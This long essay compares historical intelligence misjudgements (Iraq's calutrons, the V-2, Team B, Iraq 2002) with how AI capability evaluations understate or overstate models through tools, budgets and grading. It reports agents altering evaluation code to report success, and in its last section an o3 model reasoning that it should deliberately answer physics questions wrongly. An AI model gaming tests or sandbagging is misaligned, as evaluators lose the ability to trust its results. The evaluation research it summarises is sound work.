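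Analysts had left calutrons off their list of enrichment methods to look for, a failure of coverage in the terms used for negative results. Gsponer cites two American papers, published after the war, which report that unpublished US studies in the late 1970s had identified calutrons as a possible path for a country with a secret weapons programme. Evidently that conclusion did not reach, or did not persuade, the people watching Iraq ten years later. A longer list would not have been enough, because Iraq was also developing centrifuges with extensive foreign help, and analysts were already looking for those. Inspectors still found restricted steel, carbon-fibre rotors and specialised machine tools in abundance, which points to a failure of sensitivity.

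IAEA inspectors regularly visited the reactors at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while Iraqi engineers built several generations of electromagnetic equipment elsewhere on the same site. The inspectors' job was to account for the nuclear material Iraq had declared. They normally had no right to enter other buildings, even the one next door, so even an inspector who knew all about calutrons would not have seen them. Inspectors could ask for a special inspection if they had specific grounds, but the agency had never done so. It assumed that national intelligence services would find secret plants, yet its directors had a policy of not working with those services.

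The third failure was in interpreting clues that people did see. During the war, American planners listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. An aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The planners concluded that the site was important, and bombers destroyed it, but they still did not know what it was for. The first inspectors ruled out both centrifuges and missiles. They found an electricity supply far too large for an ordinary factory, which made sense once someone thought of calutrons.

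People who had worked with calutrons could recognize Iraq's calutron program quickly. John Googin was a veteran of the wartime project, whose machines were housed at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. According to a biographical article from Y-12, he looked at inspection photographs in 1991 and soon picked out the places where Iraq was trying to build similar plants. The article adds that missiles later destroyed all the sites he identified, which is hard to reconcile with Davis and Kay's account of wartime air raids on Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat.

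Iraq also tried to hide what its purchases were for. Hamza said that the atomic energy chairman divided each shopping list among several ministries and avoided ordering related items from the same company. European foundries cast large pieces of iron to a rough shape that didn't reveal their purpose, and Iraqi factories finished them. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantity of ordinary goods should have alerted anyone, which is reasonable because developing countries buy iron, copper and pumps for many reasons. But an analyst who had calutrons in mind would at least have known which purchases to add together.

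### Testing the dust

The inspectors in 1991 had one technique that did not depend on finding the machines. They wiped surfaces with cloth, collected soil, plants and water, and sent the samples to laboratories. They took 464 samples of this kind in the first eight inspections. The laboratories found uranium with an altered isotopic composition that matched nothing Iraq had declared. Some of it contained so little uranium-235 that only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced it.

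Although no one believed that Iraq was ahead of the West in lasers, experts took a while to accept that anyone would use such an old and wasteful method, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. They were now resisting laboratory results as well as an argument. After three inspections, the samples and other evidence were overwhelming. How much the samples contributed is uncertain. Davis and Kay focus mainly on the defector and the truck convoy, while the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), written by the head of the agency's own sampling laboratory, gives the samples a central role.

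The technique works because enrichment of any kind changes the proportions of uranium-235 and uranium-238, and no plant can contain every particle. Natural uranium has almost the same proportions everywhere, so a particle with different proportions shows that someone has enriched uranium, even if the laboratory does not know how. NSA had needed clean typewriters to compare with the embassy's, but here natural uranium is the standard. The IAEA says its instruments can now detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium in a sample.

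The IAEA's governing board approved such sampling in 1995, and inspectors began using it routinely in 1996, at first mainly in enrichment plants and shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. In 1997 the board adopted the model for an Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its existing agreement with the agency. The protocol gives inspectors wider access and lets them check for nuclear activities that the country has not declared. The two reforms work together, since inspectors can wipe surfaces for samples only in buildings they are allowed to enter.

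IAEA staff told the Office of Technology Assessment that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's work. The office pointed out that Iraq might have moved the work away from Tuwaitha if it had known about the sampling. The move would have made the programme more expensive and perhaps easier to notice by other means, but it would also have put the work out of the inspectors' reach.

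Sampling can also mislead. In Iraq, a visiting scientist from an American weapons laboratory left particles from the laboratory at several sites, which produced false readings until someone traced them. One building's concrete contained almost as much natural uranium as ore does. Before accusing a government, inspectors have to rule out natural sources and the possibility that a particle of enriched uranium came from far away.

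Distance is a more serious limit. According to a discussion of Iran by the Washington Institute, an American policy research centre, wide-area sampling can detect a small enrichment operation from about 30 kilometres at most, depending on the weather. Covering a large country would require many collection points and constant laboratory work. Dillon, a former IAEA official, argues that nobody should start without a reasonable idea of the cost. A small, carefully run plant at an unknown location might therefore escape detection, and inspectors have fewer chances to get close in countries that have not accepted an Additional Protocol.

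Some work leaves no altered uranium to find. A plant releases nothing until it starts up, and engineers can design a bomb and test its non-nuclear parts without enriching anything. Albright and Hamza thought such work, on a small scale, was hard to detect even under the very intrusive inspections Iraq had to accept after the war. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* notes that major revelations still came only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995. In 1998, Albright and Hamza worried most that Iraq might buy or steal ready-made bomb material from the former Soviet Union, and so not need to enrich uranium at all.

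## Cases in which assessors overestimated

Assessors underestimated Egypt's missile teams, the Soviet titanium submarine, the bugged typewriters and Iraq's calutrons. But they have also feared weapons that turned out to be much weaker than they thought, or that did not exist. If they overestimate as often as they underestimate, the four cases show only that assessors make mistakes, not that they tend to underrate unfamiliar means.

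### The weight of a rocket

From early 1943, British officials argued about a rocket that Germany was developing at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, the V-2, which was the first long-range ballistic missile. By June they had photographs of it. Air Scientific Intelligence's *Miracle Weapons* (1943), an interim report from that month, estimated that the rocket was about 38 feet long and 6 to 7 feet across, and weighed 40 to 80 tons.

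After the war, *The Mechanism of the German Rocket Bomb ("V2")* (Perring, 1945) described the real weapon. It was 46 feet long and weighed 12.5 tons at launch, with a warhead of nearly a ton. The analysts' size estimates had been fairly close, but their weight estimates were three to six times too high.

Much of this error came from assuming that the object in the photographs burned solid fuel. British rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant. According to a *Thomas Hawksley Lecture*, British designers had chosen a solid charge over liquid fuel for anti-aircraft rockets, which have to reach their targets quickly. Weapons and Warfare explains that solid fuel burns inside the casing, so the whole casing has to withstand a pressure of 30 to 80 bars. A steel casing the size of the object in the photographs would have been about two inches thick and weighed about 20 tons. Fuel and a warhead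 would have brought the total to about 40 tons.

The German designers had avoided the heavy casing. They stored alcohol and liquid oxygen in two light tanks, and a steam turbine drove pumps that forced both liquids into a separate combustion chamber. The chamber had to withstand about 300 pounds per square inch (20 bars), but the tanks needed only enough pressure to keep them from collapsing. Perring puts the outer skin at about 0.025 inches thick, an eightieth of what a solid-fuel rocket would have needed. More than two-thirds of the V-2's launch weight was fuel.

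Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, used the high weight estimate to argue that there was no rocket. In Weapons and Warfare's reconstruction, he reasoned that a heavy rocket would need an enormous charge of solid fuel and a conspicuous gun or ramp to launch it, and that nobody had found such a structure. Weapons and Warfare also reports that at a meeting on 29 June 1943 he called an 80-ton rocket absurd and said the Germans had built dummies to frighten the British.

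Cherwell was right to doubt the 80-ton rocket. The V-2's engine produced about 60,000 pounds of thrust, enough to lift the 28,000-pound V-2 but not even a 40-ton rocket, which would have weighed nearly 90,000 pounds. But he concluded that the Germans had no rocket at all, when he had shown only that one design was implausible.

Other officials accepted the weight and expected a terrible weapon. Hunt, a Royal Air Force officer, writes in his history *Lost In Space* that R. V. Jones, the head of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, at first thought the rocket could carry a ten-ton warhead to London. In July 1944 the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, urged the War Cabinet to start evacuating a million people. His ministry expected more than 100,000 deaths a month. Evacuations began in August, around the time captured documents, prisoners and the wreckage of two test rockets established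 that the warhead weighed about one ton.

The assumption of solid fuel can't explain every mistake. In Hunt's account, Jones already had liquid fuel in mind when he suggested a ten-ton warhead, and Cherwell objected that a single-stage liquid-fuel rocket could not fly 150 to 200 miles. Some of the high figures came from informants. One German prisoner, a tank expert who had been reliable on other subjects, described a 120-ton rocket with a 60-to-80-ton warhead. Cherwell also doubted that Germany would spend so much on such an inefficient and inaccurate weapon. The V-2 was a poor investment and had no appreciable effect on the outcome of the war, but Germany built it anyway, as Iraq later built its calutrons.

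The belief that the rocket was heavy also misled assessors about how the Germans would launch it. In *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (1943), Sandys, the member of Parliament who led the inquiry, inferred from the rocket's size and weight that it would probably need firing sites with railway lines and turntables. Cherwell persuaded the Chiefs of Staff to look for giant launching tubes. Allied bombers dropped 120,000 tons of bombs on suspected sites in northern France and Belgium, but post-war analysts found that this had almost no effect on the V-2 campaign. The real rocket rose slowly from a small stand that crews could set up on almost any open ground.

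On 7 September 1944 Sandys announced that the Battle of London was over, because the Chiefs of Staff believed that Allied troops now held every site from which a rocket could reach the city. The next day a V-2 launched from The Hague killed three people in west London. Jones had already worked out that the rocket needed only a small concrete pad, and five weeks earlier the Joint Intelligence Committee had warned that about a thousand rockets might exist.

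### Team B and the submarine detector

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outsiders examine the evidence behind the official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Two panels studied technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and is usually the one called "Team B". Its report, released as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), accused the official estimators of mirror-imaging. It argued that because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, the estimators assumed Soviet leaders did too.

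One chapter dealt with the detection of American missile submarines, which were safe only as long as the Soviet Navy couldn't find them. The United States tracked submarines mainly by sound. The Soviet Union was behind in that technology, and since the mid-1960s it had done a great deal of research on other methods, using magnetism, radar, lasers and the disturbance a submarine leaves in the water. According to the official estimate for 1975, the Soviet Union had little chance of being able to find or track submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

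Team B had good reason to object that the forecast was too confident, since American scientists had done little work on these methods and the estimators admitted that they knew too little about the Soviet research. But Team B also wrote that, given so much Soviet effort, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

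Team B worded its claim cautiously, and also wrote that nobody could forecast Soviet success until neutral scientists had reviewed the evidence. It said the only certainty was that the chances were above zero. Still, it had treated the fact that nobody had seen a detector as a possible sign that one was in service.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Bayes' rule shows when such an inference is valid. As in the formula for a negative result, *p* is the probability before the search that the capability exists. Let *a* be the probability of finding no trace if it exists, and *b* the probability of finding no trace if it does not. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the capability exists is

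*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

This is greater than *p* only if *a* is greater than *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Subtracting *pa* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *p* gives *a* > *b*. Finding nothing raises the probability of a capability only if that result is more likely when the capability exists than when it doesn't.

A search for a hidden weapon rarely meets this condition. If there is no weapon, searchers nearly always find nothing, so *b* is close to 1, and even perfect concealment can barely raise *a* above *b*.

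The mistake is tempting because finding nothing does make a hidden detector more likely. Suppose an assessor gives a 30% chance to a detector that the search would certainly reveal, 10% to one that it could not reveal, and 60% to no detector. Finding nothing rules out the first possibility and raises the probability of a hidden detector from 10% to 14%. But it also raises the probability of no detector from 60% to 86%, so the probability of any detector falls from 40% to 14%.

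Silence can be evidence when a government has a reason to impose it only if it has something to hide. Suppose that scientists normally publish their work, and that there is a 60% chance they stop if their government is building a weapon from it and a 20% chance if it is not. An assessor who initially puts the chance of a weapon program at 20% should raise it to 43% when the papers stop. Team B could have argued this way if Soviet papers on submarine wakes had stopped appearing just as the research began to succeed. Instead, it argued from effort. Heavy spending did make success more likely, but the lack of any visible result was, if anything, slight evidence against success.

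Later evidence partly supported Team B's suspicion. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) reports that a Soviet submarine once followed an American missile submarine for six days, and that a declassified CIA report describes Soviet tracking technology that did not use sonar. The official estimators seem to have been too dismissive of tracking. But following one submarine is much easier than finding a whole fleet in the open ocean, which the estimators had thought the Soviets were least likely to manage.

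### The defence of Team B

The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and argues that American estimates today have some of the same faults. One of Team B's complaints was that the estimators looked at each Soviet programme separately, found it unimportant, and so missed the combined effect. The Alfa submarine and Egypt's missiles are good examples of how that approach can go wrong.

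A subcommittee of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). It approved of outside review and thought the two technical panels had been constructive. It mainly criticised the organisers for filling Pipes's panel with people of one outlook, which it said "predetermined" the outcome. The panel's own report says the organisers deliberately chose members known to take a gloomier view than the agencies.

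Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that an experiment meant to explain past errors should use people who disagreed with the estimators. Anyone reviewing the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that alarmed Americans around 1960, would have picked people who had doubted it. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the subcommittee had judged the procedure without asking who was right. The estimators had wrongly said that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, and later that it was unlikely to build substantially more.

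Wallop's argument is the stronger of the two because it rests on a record of failed predictions. That record was a good reason to distrust the estimators' view of Soviet aims, but it was much weaker evidence for a submarine detector, since the United States could see and count missile launchers. Senator Gary Hart, who thought the whole exercise was a disguised political effort, wrote that worst-case analysis has value but that the president also needs to know what is likely.

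### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also believed it had mobile factories for biological weapons and perhaps 500 tons of chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for these weapons after the invasion, found that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. It found no mobile factories or substantial chemical stocks.

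President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to explain why American intelligence had overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. Its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq begins with an earlier underestimate. In November 1990 analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. In 1991 they discovered how much they had missed. The commission called this discovery "humbling" and wrote that it influenced analysts' assessments throughout the 1990s and afterwards. During 2002 the analysts worried that they might be facing another such surprise.

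In 1990 the analysts had taken a lack of evidence to mean that Iraq was not doing much. By 2002 some of them took it to mean that Iraq was hiding things well. In both years they needed to ask how likely they were to detect a programme if one existed, and the answer depended on the weapon. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2004 that nuclear facilities, unlike chemical or biological ones, are usually large, expensive and dependent on imports, and are hard to disguise as ordinary industry. Failing to find nuclear facilities was therefore better evidence of their absence than failing to find chemical or biological ones, although Iraq had weakened that evidence by keeping inspectors out since 1998.

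The main nuclear evidence was a set of high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy in 2001. The CIA and most other agencies thought they were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets, and the Survey Group later agreed. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. This match would be a remarkable coincidence if the tubes were for centrifuges, so it should have made the CIA much less confident that they were.

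The CIA dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a "cover story". Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement was weak evidence either way, but analysts treated it as a further sign of deception. They also relied on Army specialists who had called the tubes a poor choice for rockets. These specialists later told the commission that they had not known how precisely the tubes for the Iraqi rocket, or for similar Italian and American rockets, had to be made.

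The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not restarting its programme. The commission called this shifting the burden of proof. Under that standard, no ordinary search could have changed their minds, however thorough.

Between 2001 and 2002 the United States more than doubled its satellite and aerial photography of suspected weapons sites in Iraq. Analysts didn't know how much the coverage had grown. When they saw more activity at ammunition depots, they concluded that Iraq was doing more, although much of the apparent increase may have come from taking more pictures.

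### How much the surprise of 1991 explains

When reporters asked what had gone wrong, Laurence Silberman, one of the commission's two chairmen, blamed old assumptions from the 1991 war, according to RFE/RL. But the memory of 1991 can't be the whole explanation, because analysts had it in mind all through the 1990s without concluding that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. As late as December 2000, they wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to do so. They began to change their view in 2001, after learning about the tubes. The surprise of 1991 probably made them more willing to believe the worst about the tubes, and the Army specialists' mistake then gave them more confidence. For biological weapons, they depended almost entirely on an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

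Some critics suspect political pressure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the change between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The commission found no evidence of pressure, and every analyst it asked denied that pressure had changed their judgements. These denials deserve some weight, but people do not always notice what has influenced them, and may not want to admit it. Officials also went further than the analysts did. The Arms Control Association points out that administration officials, including the president, made definite public statements that the estimate, with its many qualifications, did not appear to support.

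In 2002, American analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq was pursuing centrifuges, the standard method of enriching uranium. American agencies had predicted in 1994 that Iraq would probably choose this method if it restarted its program. So although analysts had missed an unfamiliar method before 1991, the 2002 error did not come from becoming too willing to believe in strange ones. A longer list of enrichment methods would not have prevented it, but a serious look at the rockets for which Iraq wanted its aluminum tubes might have.

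The commission recommended that agencies set up groups to argue against the prevailing view. It added that these groups must not argue only for a harder line, a flaw it saw in Team B.

### Selection, hindsight and the cost of caution

Famous intelligence failures are a poor sample of intelligence work, because historians have little reason to write about an analyst who correctly dismissed a rumour. A successful prediction of an attack can also appear wrong if the enemy calls off the attack because it has lost surprise.

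In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) takes this point from an earlier writer on the 1973 war. He also repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year people came to him predicting war, and he told them it would not happen. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. His record was excellent if each year counts equally, but it didn't help anyone who needed to know about the two world wars.

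Hindsight causes a different problem by making the right clue easy to pick out. In August 1943 Sandys reported that engineers had studied photographs of a huge building at Watten in northern France and thought it was meant to handle large quantities of liquid. A reader who knows about the V-2 will immediately think of liquid fuel. But nothing marked this report as more believable than the others British officials were reading, which said that the rocket had flown in South America, that a ship could fire it, and that a compressor would drive it out of a tube.

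Betts argued that reorganising agencies or improving their procedures cannot eliminate intelligence failures. The usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis or appointing someone to argue the other side, solve some problems but create others. Israeli commanders, for example, thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October. No attack came in May, and afterwards the chief of staff, David Elazar, could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers. He was right in October but couldn't persuade his colleagues.

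Suppose assessors hear 1,000 rumours of unfamiliar weapons, of which 20 are true. With a strict standard of evidence, they accept 10 of the true rumours and 10 of the false ones. With a looser standard, they accept 18 true rumours and 150 false ones, a gain of eight real weapons and 140 false alarms. The looser standard could be worthwhile if missing a weapon would be catastrophic and a false alarm led only to further investigation, but not if each false alarm led to a new weapons programme, the evacuation of a city or a war.

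Betts also held that the worst failures come mostly from leaders who dismiss a correct estimate. The announcement that the Battle of London was over fits this well, but Iraq in 2002 fits less well because the estimate itself was wrong. *Enemies of Intelligence*, the CIA's review of a later book by Betts, agrees with him that a standard of "zero defects" is unrealistic and hinders useful reform.

These objections defeat the broad claim that assessors generally underrate rivals. A handful of well-known cases can't show how often assessors err in each direction, and the overestimates of the V-2 and Iraq were as serious as many of the underestimates. The narrower claim about channels is better supported, because it concerns how a mistake arises, and in several cases documents from the time record the assessors' reasoning. But it needs amending, because an assessor who assumes the wrong channel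 may overestimate the capability as easily as underestimate it, or do both at once, as the British did in 1943.

Betts's trade-off applies only while the evidence stays the same. The wreckage from Sweden and Poland was evidence against both Cherwell, who had said there was no rocket, and the officials who feared a ten-ton warhead. The British could have made some of this progress a year earlier without new evidence, by using the approximate dimensions from the photographs to recalculate the weight for a rocket with liquid fuel, thin walls and a pump.

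## AI models tested without the right tools, time or instructions

AI evaluators build part of what they assess, unlike the assessors in the historical cases, who studied machines that somebody else had built. They decide which tools a model gets, what its instructions say, what software connects it to the task, and how much time and computing power it may use. The same model can score very differently under different setups, so a score reflects both the model and its setup. An evaluator who attributes the score to the model alone may conclude that it lacks an ability when it only lacked the tools, time or instructions to show it.

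Davidson and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure the effect in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. They collected published techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as giving it tools, wording its instructions better, building a scaffold, or picking the best of several answers. Because the techniques helped with different tasks, the team compared them by estimating how much more computing power in training would have produced the same gain. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Those that needed extra training typically cost less than 1% of what the original training had cost. The multiples are rough because the team relied on other people's results and ran no experiments. But if they are even approximately right, users can make a model much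 more capable after its release, and a negative result from before the release can go out of date even though the model itself has not changed.

In 2024, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found that changes in elicitation (how a model is set up for a test) made a much larger difference on certain agent tasks than changing the model version. *Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers, cites this work.

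### Missing tools and muddled instructions

A language model produces text, so to run a program it has to write a command that the scaffold recognises, and the scaffold has to run the command and return the output. If the scaffold doesn't recognise the command, or the program isn't installed, the model fails for a reason unrelated to the skill under test. A missing tool can make a channel completely unavailable, which is a failure of coverage. Repeating the test won't help unless the model is able to build or install the tool itself.

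Most tests of agents record only whether the agent passed or failed, which hides such problems. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should also read the logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent received, did and produced. The team read hundreds of logs from well-known tests and checked the patterns they found against reports from organisations that evaluate models. They cite earlier studies in which errors in using tools accounted for more than half of all failed tasks, and others in which adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%.

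The score an agent gains when its tools are fixed is a better guide to how much capability a test has missed than the number of failures with tool errors. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks and runs into tool errors in 30 of the 60 it fails, fixing the tools could raise its score to 70 at most. The gain would be much smaller if many of those 30 tasks were also too hard for it.

The test, the scaffold and the company that provides the model may each supply some of the instructions, so problems with them can be harder to see. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which a test's instructions about when not to answer conflicted with the scaffold's prompts, and accuracy fell. Companies also train their models in ways that make them work less well in other people's scaffolds, so a model may do better in a scaffold adapted to it.

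Even when an agent does the work correctly, the grading may be wrong. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led evaluators to underestimate one Claude model by 16%. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, evaluators underestimated another Claude model by 17% because the grading accepted too narrow a range of answers.

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They measured the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the test to understate the best agents' performance on this measure by nearly 50%.

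Small faults can lower the score this much because the measure requires several successes in a row. An agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts will succeed five times in a row 59% of the time. If a confused simulated customer spoils one in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded, the success rate falls to 81% for single attempts and 35% for five in a row.

Evaluators who read the logs can also find that a score is too high. Agents have found the answers to security puzzles in blog posts, and some have altered the evaluation code to report success. About half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a widely used programming test, would not satisfy the software's maintainers. An evaluator who reads the logs should therefore expect to lower some scores and raise others.

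### How long the model may work

Evaluators usually limit how long an agent can run by capping the hours, money, turns, or *tokens* (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it can use. Until recently these limits made little difference, because most models got stuck early and extra time only increased the cost.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, found that this had changed by November 2025, at least for attacks on computer systems. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private tests with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra budget than older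 ones.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an attempt of 50 million tokens far exceeds that limit. AISI therefore added a tool to the scaffold that condensed the earlier part of a run, so that the model could keep track of what it had already tried.

In these tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a model succeeds at a rate of *r* with a budget of *B* tokens, then with a larger budget of *N* tokens it succeeds at a rate of about

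*r* + *k* log₂(*N*/*B*)

where *k* is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so *k* is about 5.4 points. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported a rate of about 17%, and one who went on to 100 million would have found about 35%. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since no model succeeds more than 100% of the time, but nothing in the 10-million-token result alone would tell the evaluator how much further the rate could rise.

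Many short attempts cannot always replace one long one. Twenty-five attempts of 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one of 50 million. If every short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time. But an average success rate of 5% can also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and cannot finish the other 19 within the limit, in which case repeating the attempts does not help. The tasks that models solved only after 10 million tokens suggest that some of AISI's tests were closer to the second case.

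A single long attempt is not very expensive. At the limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. But a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each, which raises the total cost. At the average price, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000.

AISI made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and it could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. It also notes that, according to results from METR, very large budgets may not help with all software tasks. *Beyond Success Rate*, a study of AI agents in computer security, found that defensive investigations depend more on disciplined use of tools than on the amount of reasoning.

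### Old models in published studies

Doctors, lawyers and officials get much of what they believe about AI from academic papers, many of which test models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag*, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, measured how common this is. They searched for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 that mentioned language models. They used a language model to read the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that had tested named models on practical work. About a third of these were in medicine.

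One analysis compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the best model available to the public when researchers ran that paper's study, using the models' scores on an index that combines results from many tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5.

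The estimated gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This smaller figure doesn't rely on that assumption, but researchers who record test dates may also take more care to use a recent model. The typical gap probably lies between the two figures.

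The papers also reported little about elicitation. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Of 524 full texts that tested such a model, 21.2% reported whether the mode was on. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. Some researchers may have used good tools without mentioning them, so these figures don't show how often elicitation was weak, but they do show that readers usually can't tell. About half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about AI in general, not only about the models tested.

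Several modest handicaps can add up to a large one. If shortcomings in nine aspects of a set-up, such as the choice of model, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold, each reduce a system's performance by 10%, and their effects are independent, the system keeps 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its performance. *Frontier Lag* applies this reasoning to a programming test on which a well-equipped Claude model scored 80.8%, and estimates that nine downgrades would reduce the score to 9.9%. The estimate is only illustrative, because the researchers had direct measurements for just three of the nine steps, and in each of those the model changed as well as the set-up. Strength in one aspect can also compensate for weakness in another.

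The audit did not repeat any of the tests, so it cannot show how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a better model. If old models were the main reason for reports of failure, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the best available. The researchers expected this pattern but did not find it. Readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from a paper if they apply its result to newer systems, as analysts did when they judged Iraq's calutrons by the American machines of 1944.

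### A test with no planted way in

In November 2026, AISI ran a test with a large budget and very few instructions. The test used a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI had deliberately left a weak route through each of its earlier, easier ranges. The new range, Zero Energy, had no planted route, so a model could succeed only by finding a way in that the designers had not intended.

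Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. The models had to gain administrative control of the systems in the research part of the network. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, they received only this goal, with no login details or internet access. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.

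AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

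A technical fault unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of reliability under these conditions, though a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

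Besides applying known techniques, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A scaffold that limited them to a fixed set of tools would have prevented much of this.

A lower token limit could also have hidden the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its successful runs would have counted as failures under the 50-million-token limit in AISI's earlier study. At the median run's price per token, the $50 run used about 22 million. A limit of 10 million would therefore probably have stopped all 12 runs, and more attempts would not have helped unless the model had used fewer tokens under the lower limit. An evaluator could then have reported that the model was unable to attack a well-defended network successfully.

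A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, an advantage that a real attacker might not have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect began like an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence about taking over a network from within than about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

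No security team monitored the network or responded to the attack, and AISI had switched off one group of built-in Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer possible ways in but also less to search through.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is harder to interpret than the other models' success. Thesis9 reports that, according to AISI, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The test was also all-or-nothing, so Sol's zero doesn't show how close it came. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a more graduated comparison, in which Sol was clearly weaker than GPT-6 Astra but far from helpless. Of 226 challenges of varying difficulty that used real systems, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

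### When a model does less than it can

Sometimes a model has the tools, time and instructions it needs and still performs below its ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case where OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly, because it would be penalised for doing too well.

More computing time or better software would be the wrong remedy when a model holds back, since the model was not short of either. Extra attempts may not help, because whatever leads a model to hold back once is likely to do so again. Similarly, the operators of the typewriter bugs in Moscow could defeat any number of radio sweeps by switching the bugs off each time.

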